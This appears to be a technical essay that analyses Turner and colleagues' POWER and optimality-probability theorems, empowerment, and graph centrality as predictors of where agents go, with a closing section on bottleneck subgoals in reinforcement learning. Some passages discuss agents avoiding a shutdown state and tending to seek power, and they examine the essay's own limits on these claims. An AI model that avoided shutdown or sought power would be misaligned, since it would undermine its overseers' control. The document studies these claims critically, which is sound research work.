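$$(1-\gamma^{\ell})\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] + \gamma^{\ell}\,\text{POWER}(\text{far end}).$$

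Suppose the corridor takes five moves and its far end has a POWER of 0.9. With γ = 0.9 and uniform rewards, the entrance then has a POWER of 0.74. So POWER depends on distance, but only on the distance to states where the agent has a choice.

### Which action suits most rewards

POWER describes what an agent could do from a state. To describe what agents actually do, Turner and colleagues use optimality probability, the share of random rewards for which an action is optimal. In the candy game, waiting has an optimality probability of 1/2 as γ approaches 0. This rises to 2/3 as γ approaches 1, because two of the three final states are reached by waiting.

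The paper's first result on behaviour, proposition 6.9, holds at every γ. One example is a graph in which the agent can go left or right. Going left leads through a single state to a pair of states, and the agent can move back and forth between the two but can stay in only one of them. Going right leads to a pair with the same connections, except that the agent can stay in either. The right side therefore contains a copy of the left side. If going left is better under some assignment of rewards, swapping the rewards of each left state and its counterpart on the right makes going right better. The swap matches each assignment that favours left with a different one that favours right, so at least as many assignments favour right as left.

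In general, action $a$ is optimal at least as often as action $a'$ if two conditions hold. First, the visit distributions open to the agent after $a$ must contain a copy of those open after $a'$, where a copy is the same set with some pairs of states swapped. Second, the agent must be able to reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of the two. "At least as often" means that, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its values over the states favour $a$ as favour $a'$. A similar result holds for POWER if the agent cannot return to its current state after taking $a'$.

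Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions to mean most of the ways to arrange a given set of rewards across the states. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, all arrangements are equally likely, so a claim about most arrangements is also a claim about probability. The definition also covers the random destination, because each arrangement of "1 at one state and 0 elsewhere" corresponds to one possible destination. The step from counting to probability is less secure for real systems because, as Turner and colleagues note, people may be more likely to specify some arrangements than others.

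Theorem 6.13 covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so only resting places matter. If one set of resting places contains a copy of another, and all the remaining resting places lie outside both sets, then most reward functions favour the larger set at least as strongly as the smaller. This condition is much easier to meet than the one in proposition 6.9, because the routes to the resting places do not have to match.

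Agents therefore tend not to end up in any given state if they have several others to choose from. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. Touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of resting places open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

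### Equal shares of resting places

A lemma in the 2020 draft gives the exact probability that a far-sighted agent ends up in each state where it can stay. The lemma applies when all the routes worth taking end in such a state and rewards are independent draws from a continuous distribution, which rules out ties. The agent then goes to whichever of these states has the highest reward. Each of the $|C|$ states is equally likely to have it, so the agent ends up in each with probability $1/|C|$.

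A far-sighted robot that starts in the workshop therefore ends up in each of its four states, including "off", a quarter of the time, as it did with a random destination. Distances, degree and betweenness do not affect these shares. In the limit, no centrality score can predict better than assuming that all reachable resting places are equally likely.

Even when an agent is equally likely to prefer each resting place, some actions can be optimal more often than others. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives an example from tic-tac-toe in which five of the agent's moves end the game at once and a sixth leaves five final positions open. The agent has a random reward on every position, so it may not care about winning. If it is far-sighted, the sixth move is optimal half the time, because it leads to five of the ten final positions, and each of the other moves is optimal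 a tenth of the time. One can therefore predict the agent's move by counting the final positions that each move leads to.

The same kind of count gives the draft's best-known number, 10/11. Turner and colleagues adapt a small grid from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in which the agent usually gets its reward at one square and should avoid another that it can't leave. With a different reward, the second square could be the best one. But the agent can stay in any of 11 states, and a far-sighted agent goes to the inescapable one only if it has the highest reward. So the agent avoids that state under 10/11 of reward functions, and the share would be even closer to 1 if the agent could stay in more states.

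The 10/11 figure is correct, but every other state in the grid also fails to have the highest reward 10/11 of the time, so agents are just as unlikely to settle in any other given square. The inescapable state differs in that agents cannot pass through it. Agents that settle elsewhere may still cross an ordinary square, especially one in a busy part of the grid, but they never enter the inescapable state. As a model of shutdown, the example also depends on the choice to represent shutdown as one state out of 11.

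The lemma fails if an agent can do best by ending up in a cycle of several states. An agent that has to alternate between two states gets the average of their rewards, and Turner and colleagues remark that results for such cycles seem to depend on the reward distribution. A short calculation confirms this for an agent choosing between one state where it can stay and a cycle of two. With uniform rewards, each option is best half the time. If the rewards are instead skewed towards high values, so that the chance of a reward below $x$ is $x^2$, the single state is best 53% of the time. No score computed from the graph alone can be right in both cases, because the graph is the same.

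### The route to the best state

Betweenness may still help to predict which states far-sighted agents pass through. Let $r_{\max}$ be the reward of the best resting place. Each step that the agent spends elsewhere loses it the difference between $r_{\max}$ and the reward it gets at that step. As γ approaches 1, the best route is therefore the one with the smallest total loss:

$$\sum_{\text{states } s \text{ before arrival}} \big(r_{\max} - R(s)\big).$$

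This is a shortest-path problem in which each state is weighted by how far its reward falls below the best state's. If there is only one route to the best state, the agent takes it, just as it would with a random destination. If there are several, it may prefer a longer one. Suppose the best state has a reward of 0.9. A route through one state with a reward of 0.1 loses 0.8, but a route through two states with rewards of 0.7 and 0.6 loses only 0.5, so the agent takes the longer route. Ordinary betweenness counts only the routes with the fewest steps, so it excludes this one.

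Extra steps lower the return on average, so shorter routes should still be optimal more often than longer ones. How closely betweenness matches the passage probability depends on how many near-shortest routes the graph has. The match is as good as it was for random destinations if there is only one route between each pair of states, but it will be worse in an open grid.

### Symmetries instead of rankings

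Proposition 6.9 and theorem 6.13 have symmetry conditions, which require one part of the graph to fit inside another after some states are relabelled. The proofs don't refer to centrality, and both results can apply even when the agent isn't heading for a more central state.

Unlike a centrality score, the symmetry conditions often give no answer. Suppose that going left leads immediately to a final state, and going right leads through a long corridor to three final states. At γ = 1, going right is more likely to be optimal, by theorem 6.13. At γ = 0.5, proposition 6.9 doesn't apply, because every route on the right takes longer to reach its final state than the route on the left. One then has to calculate the answer for the particular reward distribution.

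Even where the theorems apply, their results don't always combine into a ranking. In the example with the left and right pairs, the agent can also go to a final state with no further moves. Most arrangements of rewards give the left pair more POWER than this final state, and most give the right pair more than the left. Turner and colleagues point out that most arrangements need not satisfy both inequalities, since the two majorities may consist of different arrangements.

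Tarsney's doubt about ranking options by power rests on a proof that no notion of power useful for nearly all goals can order every pair of options. Tarsney expects better predictions when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Similarly, the theorems are most informative when one option keeps nearly all outcomes available and the other keeps almost none, as when it leads only to a single shutdown state.

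Anyone who knows the whole graph can avoid the problem by drawing random reward functions, finding the optimal policy for each, and recording what the agent does. Turner bounds the error of the resulting estimates for both POWER and optimality probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with $n$ samples the chance of an error of at least $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. About 740 samples therefore put the estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence, however many states there are. Finding each optimal policy takes longer in a bigger environment, so centrality could still be useful as a faster substitute. But its users should check it against a sample like this, at least on small graphs.

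### When the more powerful state is a detour

The first version of the informal account, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out that Turner had misinterpreted a result behind this claim. Turner amended the post, which now states that the general claim is false.

Turner and colleagues give a small counterexample. From state 1, the agent can go to state 2 or state 3. From state 2, it can stay or move on to state 3. From state 3, it can reach two resting places but can't return to state 1 or 2. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, states 2 and 3 compare as follows.

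| | Go to state 2 | Go to state 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Resting places still available | 3 | 2 |
| POWER after the move | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Share of rewards for which the move is optimal | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The move to state 2 leads to more POWER than the other move but is optimal only half as often. State 2's POWER counts the two resting places beyond state 3, but an agent at state 1 can reach them by a shorter route. Going to state 2 is therefore optimal only if the agent stays there, and state 2 is the best of the three resting places one time in three.

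Visiting state 2 to collect its reward and then moving on to state 3 is never strictly best, at any γ. Write $r$ for the reward at state 2 and $V$ for the optimal value from state 3. Passing through state 2 is worth $r + \gamma V$, staying there is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$, and going straight to state 3 is worth $V$. If $r < (1-\gamma)V$, going straight to state 3 is better than passing through. Otherwise, staying in state 2 is at least as good as passing through.

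POWER is also an average, so large gains under a minority of rewards can make it high. The optimality probability depends only on which action is best, not on the margin. Turner and colleagues compare the difference to that between a mean and a median. They also show that the two measures agree again in this example if one leaves out the routes that are never strictly best. State 2 then offers only its own resting place, which lowers its POWER to 1/2, below the 2/3 of state 3.

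The correction requires knowing where the agent starts. If state 1 had no direct edge to state 3, every agent would go to state 2 and most would continue from there. A score computed for state 2 alone would be the same with or without that edge, because the edge doesn't change the moves available from state 2. Centrality based on outgoing edges has this problem as much as POWER does.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Thorstad's example is a person who could use more money but would not rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the rule of law. The detour shows that the first claim can be true and the second false even for an agent with a single reward function and no such scruples. Thorstad also argues that the theorems do not show that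 agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. This seems to be a correct reading of the mathematics, which compares the options inside a given graph and contains no measure of harm to anyone else.

Turner has also become more critical of the work, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" in a note added to the informal account in 2023. His objection is that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

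### The five-node line

The line F–E–D–E–F shows how much γ matters. The agent can now wait in every state, rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each of the five starting states is equally likely. The numbers below come from applying the definitions directly and are not published results.

| | F (end) | E (next to end) | D (middle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER as γ → 0 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
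| POWER as γ → 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Far-sighted agent: passage probability | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Far-sighted agent: chance of resting there | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Short-sighted agent: location after one move | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.200 |
| Short-sighted agent: chance of resting there | 0.188 | 0.203 | 0.217 |

Each probability is for a single node, so the entries for F and E count twice in the total.

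The POWER rows follow from counting the states an agent can reach. In one move, an agent at F can be in two states and an agent at E or D in three. Given enough time, an agent can reach all five from anywhere, and the expected highest of five rewards is 5/6. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so a far-sighted agent is equally likely to rest in each. It goes directly there, so its passage probabilities come from the same trips as those of an agent with a random destination. They are lower than the earlier 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 because one agent in five starts in its best state and never moves.

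At each step, the short-sighted agent goes to the best state within one move, which may be the state it is already in. Each state within reach is equally likely to be the best. D therefore receives a third of the agents from each E and keeps a third of its own, which gives (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3)/5 = 0.200. Each E also receives a third of the agents from D and keeps a third of its own, but it receives half of the agents from the neighbouring F, where the only options are to stay or move to E. That gives (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3)/5 = 0.233.

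The agent keeps climbing until it reaches a state that is better than its neighbours. To rest in D, an agent that starts there needs D to be the best of the middle three nodes, which has a probability of 1/3. An agent that starts at an E needs D to be the best of four nodes, with a probability of 1/4. From an F, D must again be the best of four, and E must also be better than F or the agent would never leave, so the probability is 1/8. The total over the five starts is

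$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} = \tfrac{13}{12},$$

and dividing by 5 gives 0.217. For an E, the five probabilities are 1/3 from itself, 1/3 from the nearer F, 1/4 from D, 1/15 from the other E and 1/30 from the farther F, which average 0.203. For an F, starting there and moving outwards along the line, they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/12, 1/60 and 1/120, which average 0.188.

The best centrality measure therefore depends on the question, even on a graph with five nodes. After one move, degree has a rank correlation of 0.91 with the short-sighted agents' locations, and closeness has 0.67. For their final resting places, closeness has a rank correlation of 1, and degree has 0.91. But neither ranking is very useful for predicting resting places, because predicting 0.2 for every node, regardless of layout, would be wrong by at most 0.017.

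POWER itself turns out to agree with closeness when γ is just below 1. A far-sighted agent then loses something only in the states strictly between its start and its best state, excluding both ends. Each of these costs it 5/12 on average, the gap between the expected highest reward and the average of the other four. The expected number of such states is 2/5 from D, 3/5 from E and 6/5 from F. To a first approximation,

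$$\text{POWER} \approx \frac{5}{6} - (1-\gamma)\,c, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{6} \text{ at D},\ \tfrac{1}{4} \text{ at E},\ \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ at F}.$$

The expected number of states in between is the sum of distances from the start, minus 4, divided by 5. POWER therefore ranks the nodes in the same order as closeness. The argument works on any tree with two-way edges, as long as the agent can wait in every state. On such graphs, the objection that closeness measures distance and not control is weak, because only the time needed to reach the state it wants limits a far-sighted agent's control. The objection matters where moves are irreversible or where the agent can't stay in some states it can reach.

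## Empowerment compared with closeness in box pushing and street maps

Calculating POWER requires averaging over many reward functions. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, also measures how well placed an agent is, but needs no rewards. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) motivate the idea with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Two studies from the University of Hertfordshire compared empowerment with centrality, one in artificial worlds and one on a map of London.

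### Empowerment as a channel capacity

The definition treats the world as a communication channel. The agent puts information in by acting and gets some of it back through its sensors. Let $A$ be a sequence of $n$ actions and $S$ what the agent observes after the last one. The mutual information

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

is the uncertainty about the observation, minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the actions. The unit is the bit, the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. The result depends on how often the agent uses each sequence of actions, and empowerment takes the frequencies that make it largest:

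$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S \mid s).$$

This maximum is called the capacity of the channel. It describes what the agent could do from state $s$, not what it does.

In a deterministic world, the actions fix the observation, so $H(S \mid A)$ is zero and only $H(S)$ is left to maximise. Uncertainty is greatest when all possible observations are equally likely. If the agent can tell all states apart, its empowerment is therefore

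$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \log_2(\text{number of states it can be in after } n \text{ steps}).$$

An agent that is switched off can be in only one state, so it has zero empowerment. The counts below are for the five-node line with waiting allowed.

| Steps | F (end) | E (next to end) | D (middle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 states, 1.00 bit | 3 states, 1.58 bits | 3 states, 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 3 states, 1.58 bits | 4 states, 2.00 bits | 5 states, 2.32 bits |
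| 3 | 4 states, 2.00 bits | 5 states, 2.32 bits | 5 states, 2.32 bits |
| 4 | 5 states, 2.32 bits | 5 states, 2.32 bits | 5 states, 2.32 bits |

One-step empowerment ranks the nodes as degree does, and two-step empowerment ranks them as closeness does. With four steps there is no ranking left.

Counting a state's outgoing edges doesn't measure its empowerment when outcomes depend on chance. If every action in a state leads at random to one of the same ten outcomes, the state has ten outgoing edges but zero empowerment, because the agent's choice doesn't affect the outcome.

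### Box pushing and a scale-free network

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *On Preferred States of Agents*, asked why empowerment tends to pick out states that people also consider favourable. They used closeness as a "sanity check". Their first world is an infinite grid with an agent and a box. The agent can stand still or move to one of the four neighbouring squares, and walking into the box pushes it one square further. A state consists of the agent's position and the box's position.

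An infinite world has no closeness scores, because the distances add up to infinity. Anthony and colleagues therefore started the agent on top of the box and kept only the states it could reach within 30 actions, which gave a directed graph of 419,121 nodes. For every state with the box still in the centre, they then compared closeness with empowerment over three, five and seven steps.

Anthony and colleagues report a very strong correlation but show it only in scatter plots, without a coefficient. The plots are flat where the box is too far away to reach in $n$ steps, because empowerment is the same at all those positions. Once the box is within reach, empowerment and closeness both rise as the agent gets closer to it. They call this the horizon effect. Their map of empowerment around the box runs from 5.92 to 7.79 bits, or roughly 60 to 220 reachable states. On an empty grid an agent can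 reach 61 squares in five steps, so the lower figure is about what we would expect for five-step empowerment far from the box.

Some of the agreement may come from how Anthony and colleagues cut off the world. Even without a box, a grid that ends 30 moves from its centre has its highest closeness there. They repeated the calculation with cut-offs of 20 and 25 moves and found a nearly linear relationship between the closeness scores. But all three graphs start from the same central position, so this check cannot separate the effect of the box from that of the cut-off.

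The second world is a scale-free network, which has no such edge. A few of its nodes have very many connections and most have few. Anthony and colleagues grew it to 400,000 nodes by connecting each new node to three existing ones, favoring nodes that already had many connections. Among the most central nodes, two-step empowerment correlated strongly with closeness, and three-step empowerment correlated even more strongly. With more steps, the correlation among these nodes weakened because the agent could soon reach nearly the whole network from a central node. Empowerment cannot exceed $\log_2 400{,}000$, or 18.6 bits, and with enough steps almost every node comes close to that limit.

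### When a local count can replace a global one

Closeness requires the whole graph, while empowerment requires only the part within $n$ steps. They can still agree because both depend on counts of reachable states. If the agent can wait, closeness uses the count at every step, as the previous section showed, and empowerment uses only the count at step $n$. The two rankings agree if a state that can reach more states than another by step $n$ also tends to reach more by the other steps. This is plausible in a scale-free network, where a well-connected node reaches more nodes in the first step and other nodes take several steps to catch up.

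Empowerment can rank states differently from closeness when a doorway joins two rooms. In the earlier example with five states in each room, the doorway can reach 3 states in one step (including itself), the states beside it can reach 6, and the other room states can reach 5. One-step empowerment therefore ranks the doorway last, although it has the highest closeness. With two steps, the counts are 11, 7 and 6, which gives the same order as closeness.

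Empowerment needs a longer horizon to identify a longer passage. Suppose a corridor of seven states joins rooms of 50 states each. In two steps, an agent can reach 5 states from the middle of the corridor (2.3 bits) and 51 from an ordinary room state (5.7 bits). But the middle of the corridor has the highest closeness in the graph, and an optimal agent travelling between random states visits it on 51% of trips, compared with 2% for the ordinary room state. Using two-step empowerment to choose which states to watch would therefore miss the busiest part of the graph.

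Anthony and colleagues recommend starting with the smallest $n$ and increasing it until the agent has some freedom of action. For an agent far from the box, this helps only if $n$ keeps increasing until the box is in range, because an agent on an empty grid already has some freedom at $n = 1$. They also expect that closeness restricted to nearby nodes would have correlated about as well as empowerment did. They argue for empowerment because it also works in worlds that are infinite or partly random.

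### Differences between empowerment and POWER

In a deterministic world whose states the agent can tell apart, one-step empowerment ranks states exactly as POWER does for a very short-sighted agent, because both depend only on the number of next states. However, with uniform rewards, an eleventh next state adds only 0.008 to POWER but 0.14 bits to empowerment, which has no upper limit.

Over longer horizons, the rankings can differ. In the previous section's example, state A leads to ten states that all lead to the same final state, and state B leads through a two-state corridor to three final states. A has 3.3 bits of one-step empowerment, while B has none. From three steps onwards, A has none and B has 1.6 bits. POWER for a far-sighted agent is also higher at B (3/4) than at A (1/2). The rule of stopping at the first $n$ that gives some freedom would use one step for A and three for B,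 and wrongly rank A above B.

A larger $n$ solves that problem but removes differences between nodes elsewhere. On the five-node line, four-step empowerment is the same at every node, while POWER at γ = 0.99 is still slightly higher in the middle because discounting reduces the value of rewards reached later.

Chance can also make empowerment calculations wrong. Salge and colleagues note that most calculations assume the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two buttons opens the left door and which opens the right, and the agent sees the result before pressing one. The agent can always go through the door it wants. But the usual calculation gives zero bits, because if the agent had to choose a button before the toss, each button would open each door half the time. POWER counts the choice in full, since an optimal policy can respond to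 the toss.

If empowerment is amended to allow such responses, its value in the coin example rises to one full bit. Salge and colleagues report that feedback raised empowerment in an example Capdepuy worked out in 2010. They expect the amendment to make little difference in most settings but to require much more computation.

Turner and colleagues mention empowerment when discussing how an agent affects the people around it. They cite work on two-player games in which an agent that minimises a human's empowerment acts as an adversary and one that maximises it is helpful. They had no formal account of when agents that seek POWER take it away from others.

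### Junctions in Soho

*Empowerment and Relevant Goal Information as Alternatives to Graph-Theoretic Centrality*, a master's thesis by Clements (2019), extended the comparison to a real street network. It builds on a brain-scanning study by Javadi and colleagues (2017), who trained 25 people to find their way around Soho, in London, and then showed them videos of walks there. Each video began with the name and a photo of the destination, followed the shortest route apart from some forced detours, and stopped at certain points for questions, such as whether the goal was to the left or right. When the walk entered a new street, activity in the right posterior hippocampus, part of a brain region involved in navigation, tracked the change in degree from the previous street, while activity in the right anterior hippocampus tracked the change in closeness.

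Clements used the map, the centrality scores and the routes from this study, but not the brain data. The main graph has a node for each of the 418 junctions within 500 metres of the centre, and the correlations cover the 31 junctions of interest. Clements also tested a standard six-room grid with 627 squares. The table shows the Pearson (not rank) correlations between empowerment and each centrality measure.

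| Graph | Steps | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soho | 1 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Soho | 5 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Soho | 9 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Six rooms | 1 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Six rooms | 5 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Six rooms | 9 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

In Soho, the correlation between empowerment and closeness peaked at 0.85 with a horizon of four steps. One-step empowerment, which is little more than a count of the streets at a junction, already reached 0.79, so longer horizons added little. The results for the six rooms fit the doorway argument, since empowerment over a short horizon barely correlates with closeness there, and even at nine steps the correlation is only 0.71.

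The betweenness column comes closest to forecasting visits, because betweenness gives the traffic of optimal agents with random destinations. Five-step empowerment would predict that traffic fairly well in Soho and much less well in the six rooms. But the Soho result depends on how one draws the map. Javadi and colleagues used scores from a graph with streets as nodes and junctions as edges. When those scores are averaged over the streets at each junction, empowerment still correlates with degree at up to 0.94, but its correlation with betweenness is slightly negative at every horizon. Clements suspects this is because the betweenness scores covered all of London. If so, the junctions with the most options nearby are not the ones that people crossing the city would use.

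### How much an agent needs to know about its goal

Clements's other measure, relevant goal information, does involve goals. It is the least information about the goal that an agent needs, on average, to choose its actions while still performing well enough:

$$\min_{\pi} I(G;A \mid S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[Q] \ge U_{\min}.$$

Here $G$ is the goal, $A$ the action, $S$ the current state, and $Q$ the expected return, which falls with each step of the journey. The same information, calculated for a single state, is close to zero at a dead end, because the agent has to turn back for every goal except the dead end itself. It is high at a junction where different goals require different exits.

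On the five-node line, an optimal agent in the middle goes left for two of the five goals, goes right for two and waits for one, so it needs 1.52 bits of information about the goal to choose its move. It needs 1.37 bits at an E and 0.72 at an F. Closeness and passage probability rank the nodes in the same order.

In Soho, relevant goal information for an optimal agent had a correlation of 0.81 with closeness, 0.72 with degree and only 0.45 with betweenness. The low correlation with betweenness makes sense, since relevant goal information describes how hard the decision is for an agent already at the junction, not how often agents get there. Clements observes that weighting relevant goal information by the probability of being in each state makes its pattern look more like betweenness.

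An agent can also save information by accepting longer journeys. In Soho, a policy that gave up 4% of its return needed 20% less information about the goal. It does this by using the same route for more destinations, which should concentrate traffic on shared streets. Clements did not count the resulting visits. (Artificial agents with limited information come up again under partly trained agents.)

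### From matching scores to visits

The results do not support Clements's description of them as "preliminary evidence that human navigation employs an empowerment maximisation strategy". The participants were heading to a named destination, the video determined the route, and Clements leaves any comparison between empowerment and brain activity to future work.

The argument instead relies on two correlations, one between changes in empowerment and changes in degree, and one between changes in degree and brain activity. Both can be positive even if changes in empowerment don't correlate positively with brain activity. The highest correlation Clements found between changes in empowerment and changes in degree was 0.71. At that value, a positive correlation between changes in empowerment and brain activity is guaranteed only if the correlation between changes in degree and brain activity is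 above about 0.70.

Anthony and colleagues did not record journeys either. Their agent had no goal and built the graph by going through every possible sequence of actions. The agreement between empowerment and closeness shows that both identify well-placed states, and that an agent can sometimes recognise such states without seeing the whole map. This agreement would be evidence about visits only for agents that seek empowerment itself. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that evolved organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment, but only when they have no specific goal. They also warn that an agent built to maximise empowerment will not seek a goal state where its empowerment is low.

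On the five-node line, an agent that maximises two-step empowerment walks to the middle and stays there. Far-sighted agents with random rewards are equally likely to settle at any of the five nodes, even though the empowerment scores are the same for both kinds of agent.

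## Doorways and bottlenecks in reinforcement learning experiments

In reinforcement learning, an agent begins without knowing where the rewards are and improves by trial and error. Researchers have spent more than two decades looking for states that are useful for such an agent to reach, and their standard example is a doorway between two rooms. A few of their experiments count visits to states, but most report only how quickly the agents learn.

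### Options

Most of the experiments below use Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward it will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards, and corrects the estimate after every step. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random to keep exploring.

The method is slow when rewards are far away. Suppose a corridor takes ten moves and has a reward only at the end. The first successful trip changes only the estimate for the last move. The second trip changes the estimate for the move before it, and so on. The estimate for the first move therefore stays at zero until the tenth trip.

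Options speed this up. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the notion of an action to include whole policies that run for some time. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a probability of stopping in each state. "Go to the door" might start anywhere in a room, take the shortest way to the door and stop there. If an option $o$ starts in $s$, runs for $k$ steps and stops in $s'$, the agent updates its estimate by

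$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k \max_{a} Q(s',a) - Q(s,o)\right],$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the rewards along the way, α is the learning rate and the maximum covers both single actions and options. One update now spans $k$ steps. With an option for the first nine moves of the corridor, the estimate at the start rises on the second trip.

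Using options requires choosing where they should lead. If the agent will face many tasks in the same environment, a good subgoal is a state on the way to many destinations, so researchers turned to visit counts and centrality to find subgoals.

### Counting visits

Counting visits would pick out the area around the start, because every run visits it. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, therefore looked for states that are common on successful runs but not on failed ones. As Bacon (2013) explains in *On the Bottleneck Concept for Options Discovery*, their algorithm treats each run as a "bag" of observations and searches for observations that appear in as many successful bags and as few failed ones as possible. McGovern and Barto acknowledged that noise can easily make it give wrong results.

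One of their test environments was a grid with two rooms joined by one passage. The agent started at a random place in the left room, and the goal was in the right room. Learning improved markedly after about 25 episodes, or runs from start to goal.

In this set-up, the doorway has to be on every successful run, whatever the agent has learned. Likewise, in the earlier example of two rooms with five states each, the doorway would be on 100% of trips if every trip went from the left room to the right, compared with 64% when start and destination are random. Finding the doorway is therefore weak evidence of where agents with other goals go. Şimşek and Barto raise a related objection, that the method cannot find bottlenecks that aren't on the way to the one goal it was run with.

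Stolle and Precup removed this limitation in 2002. As Bacon describes it, they stopped distinguishing between good and bad runs and chose the most frequently visited states as subgoals. They took their runs from many tasks with different starts and goals. In a gridworld with bottlenecks, the most visited states included the bottlenecks, as they had expected.

They also tried a grid without obstacles, and the algorithm still found useful options. A state can be busy without being a bottleneck. In an empty room of 3 × 3 squares, an agent that travels between random squares and chooses evenly among shortest paths visits the centre on 52% of trips and any one corner on 26%. Yet blocking any single square would leave all the others connected.

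According to Şimşek and Barto, the subgoals found by Stolle and Precup's method become more like those found by betweenness as the number of tasks grows, as the identity between betweenness and the visits of optimal agents predicts. They also point out that the method takes a lot of computation because it needs the optimal policy for each task. Stolle and Precup therefore measured visits and found that doorways were visited most, but only for agents that had already learned their tasks.

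### Cutting the graph

Menache, Mannor and Shimkin's *Q-Cut* (2002) finds doorways without waiting for the agent to visit them often. The agent records its moves as a graph and gives the edge from $i$ to $j$ a capacity equal to the share of its visits to $i$ that continued to $j$. The algorithm then finds the set of edges with the smallest total capacity whose removal would separate a state in the starting area from the goal. It accepts the cut if

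$$\frac{|N_s|\,|N_t|}{A(N_s,N_t)}$$

is large enough, where $N_s$ and $N_t$ are the sets of states on the two sides and $A(N_s,N_t)$ is the number of edges between them. The state at the far end of each cut edge becomes a subgoal.

In the example with five states per room, an agent exploring at random takes each of the five edges out of the state beside the doorway equally often, so the edge into the doorway has a capacity of 1/5. The edge from the doorway into the far room has a capacity of 1/2. The algorithm therefore cuts the edge into the doorway. This cut has a quality of 5 × 6/1 = 30, while cutting off one ordinary room state would have a quality of 1 × 10/4 = 2.5. The doorway becomes the subgoal even though a random walker spends only half as much time there as in an ordinary room state.

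Menache and colleagues tested Q-Cut in the same two-room grid as McGovern and Barto, and in a variant of the grid with two passages. On average over 50 runs, Q-Cut improved on plain Q-learning within two or three episodes and came close to the best possible performance within 20 to 30. In a six-room maze, a version of Q-Cut that cuts each region again found its first bottleneck, on average, halfway through the first episode and its third bottleneck by the middle of the second episode.

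They also published maps of how often the agents visited each square after 25 episodes. The plain Q-learning agents spent most of their time wandering in the left room. The agents with options visited the passages more than any other squares. The result was the same in both mazes.

These maps are the most direct evidence in this literature on where agents go while they learn. The two groups of agents had the same state graph, goal and starting area, so every centrality score was the same for both, but their most visited states differed. The maps are an imperfect test of centrality, since there was only one goal and every episode started in the left room. They also cover all of training, and the early episodes are the longest. A successful episode needs to cross the passage only once, but an agent that hasn't learned the route may cross the same square of the left room dozens of times first.

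### Betweenness as a source of subgoals

In their 2008 paper, Şimşek and Barto chose subgoals directly from the state graph. A state is a subgoal if its betweenness is at least as high as that of each neighbour. They applied this rule to several standard test environments, including some without physical rooms.

In Taxi, a cab on a 5 × 5 grid picks up and delivers passengers. Betweenness peaked highest at deliveries, with lower peaks at pick-ups and at two squares that restrict movement. In Playroom, an agent handles a light switch, a ball, a bell, a music button and a toy monkey that becomes frightened if the bell rings while music is playing. The states form six clusters, one for each possible combination of light, music and monkey, and betweenness peaked where an action led from one cluster to another.

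Tic-tac-toe required information about the goal, so Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that end in a win for the agent and 0 to all others. With these weights, the highest-scoring position let the agent set up a fork, which threatens two winning moves at once.

The experiments in Playroom and two gridworlds used 100 tasks, each with a random goal state and random starts. They compared three agents: one had only the basic actions, one also had options leading to the betweenness peaks, and one had the same number of options leading to random states. Learning was much faster with the betweenness options. Random options also helped in some cases, but much less.

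A 2007 report by the same authors shows that much of the gain can come from having any options at all. In a grid of four rooms, the main subgoals were the eight squares next to the four doorways. Options leading to these squares gave the best results, but options leading to random squares also "improved performance remarkably" over basic actions alone. A long move helps the agent cover ground even if it ends at an unimportant square. In Taxi, random options did not do as well.

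Researchers disagree about what makes a doorway useful. Bacon argues that bottlenecks are intrinsically about clusters, which are regions with many connections inside and few between them. Şimşek and Barto think it is more fundamental that a doorway lies between many pairs of starts and destinations. Their gridworld Shortcut, where one long-range action connects two distant squares, is a good counterexample to the cluster view. It has no clusters for a partitioning method to separate, but betweenness peaks at both ends of the shortcut. Şimşek and Barto's view is also more useful for forecasting visits, because a partition identifies the border between two regions but not how many trips cross it.

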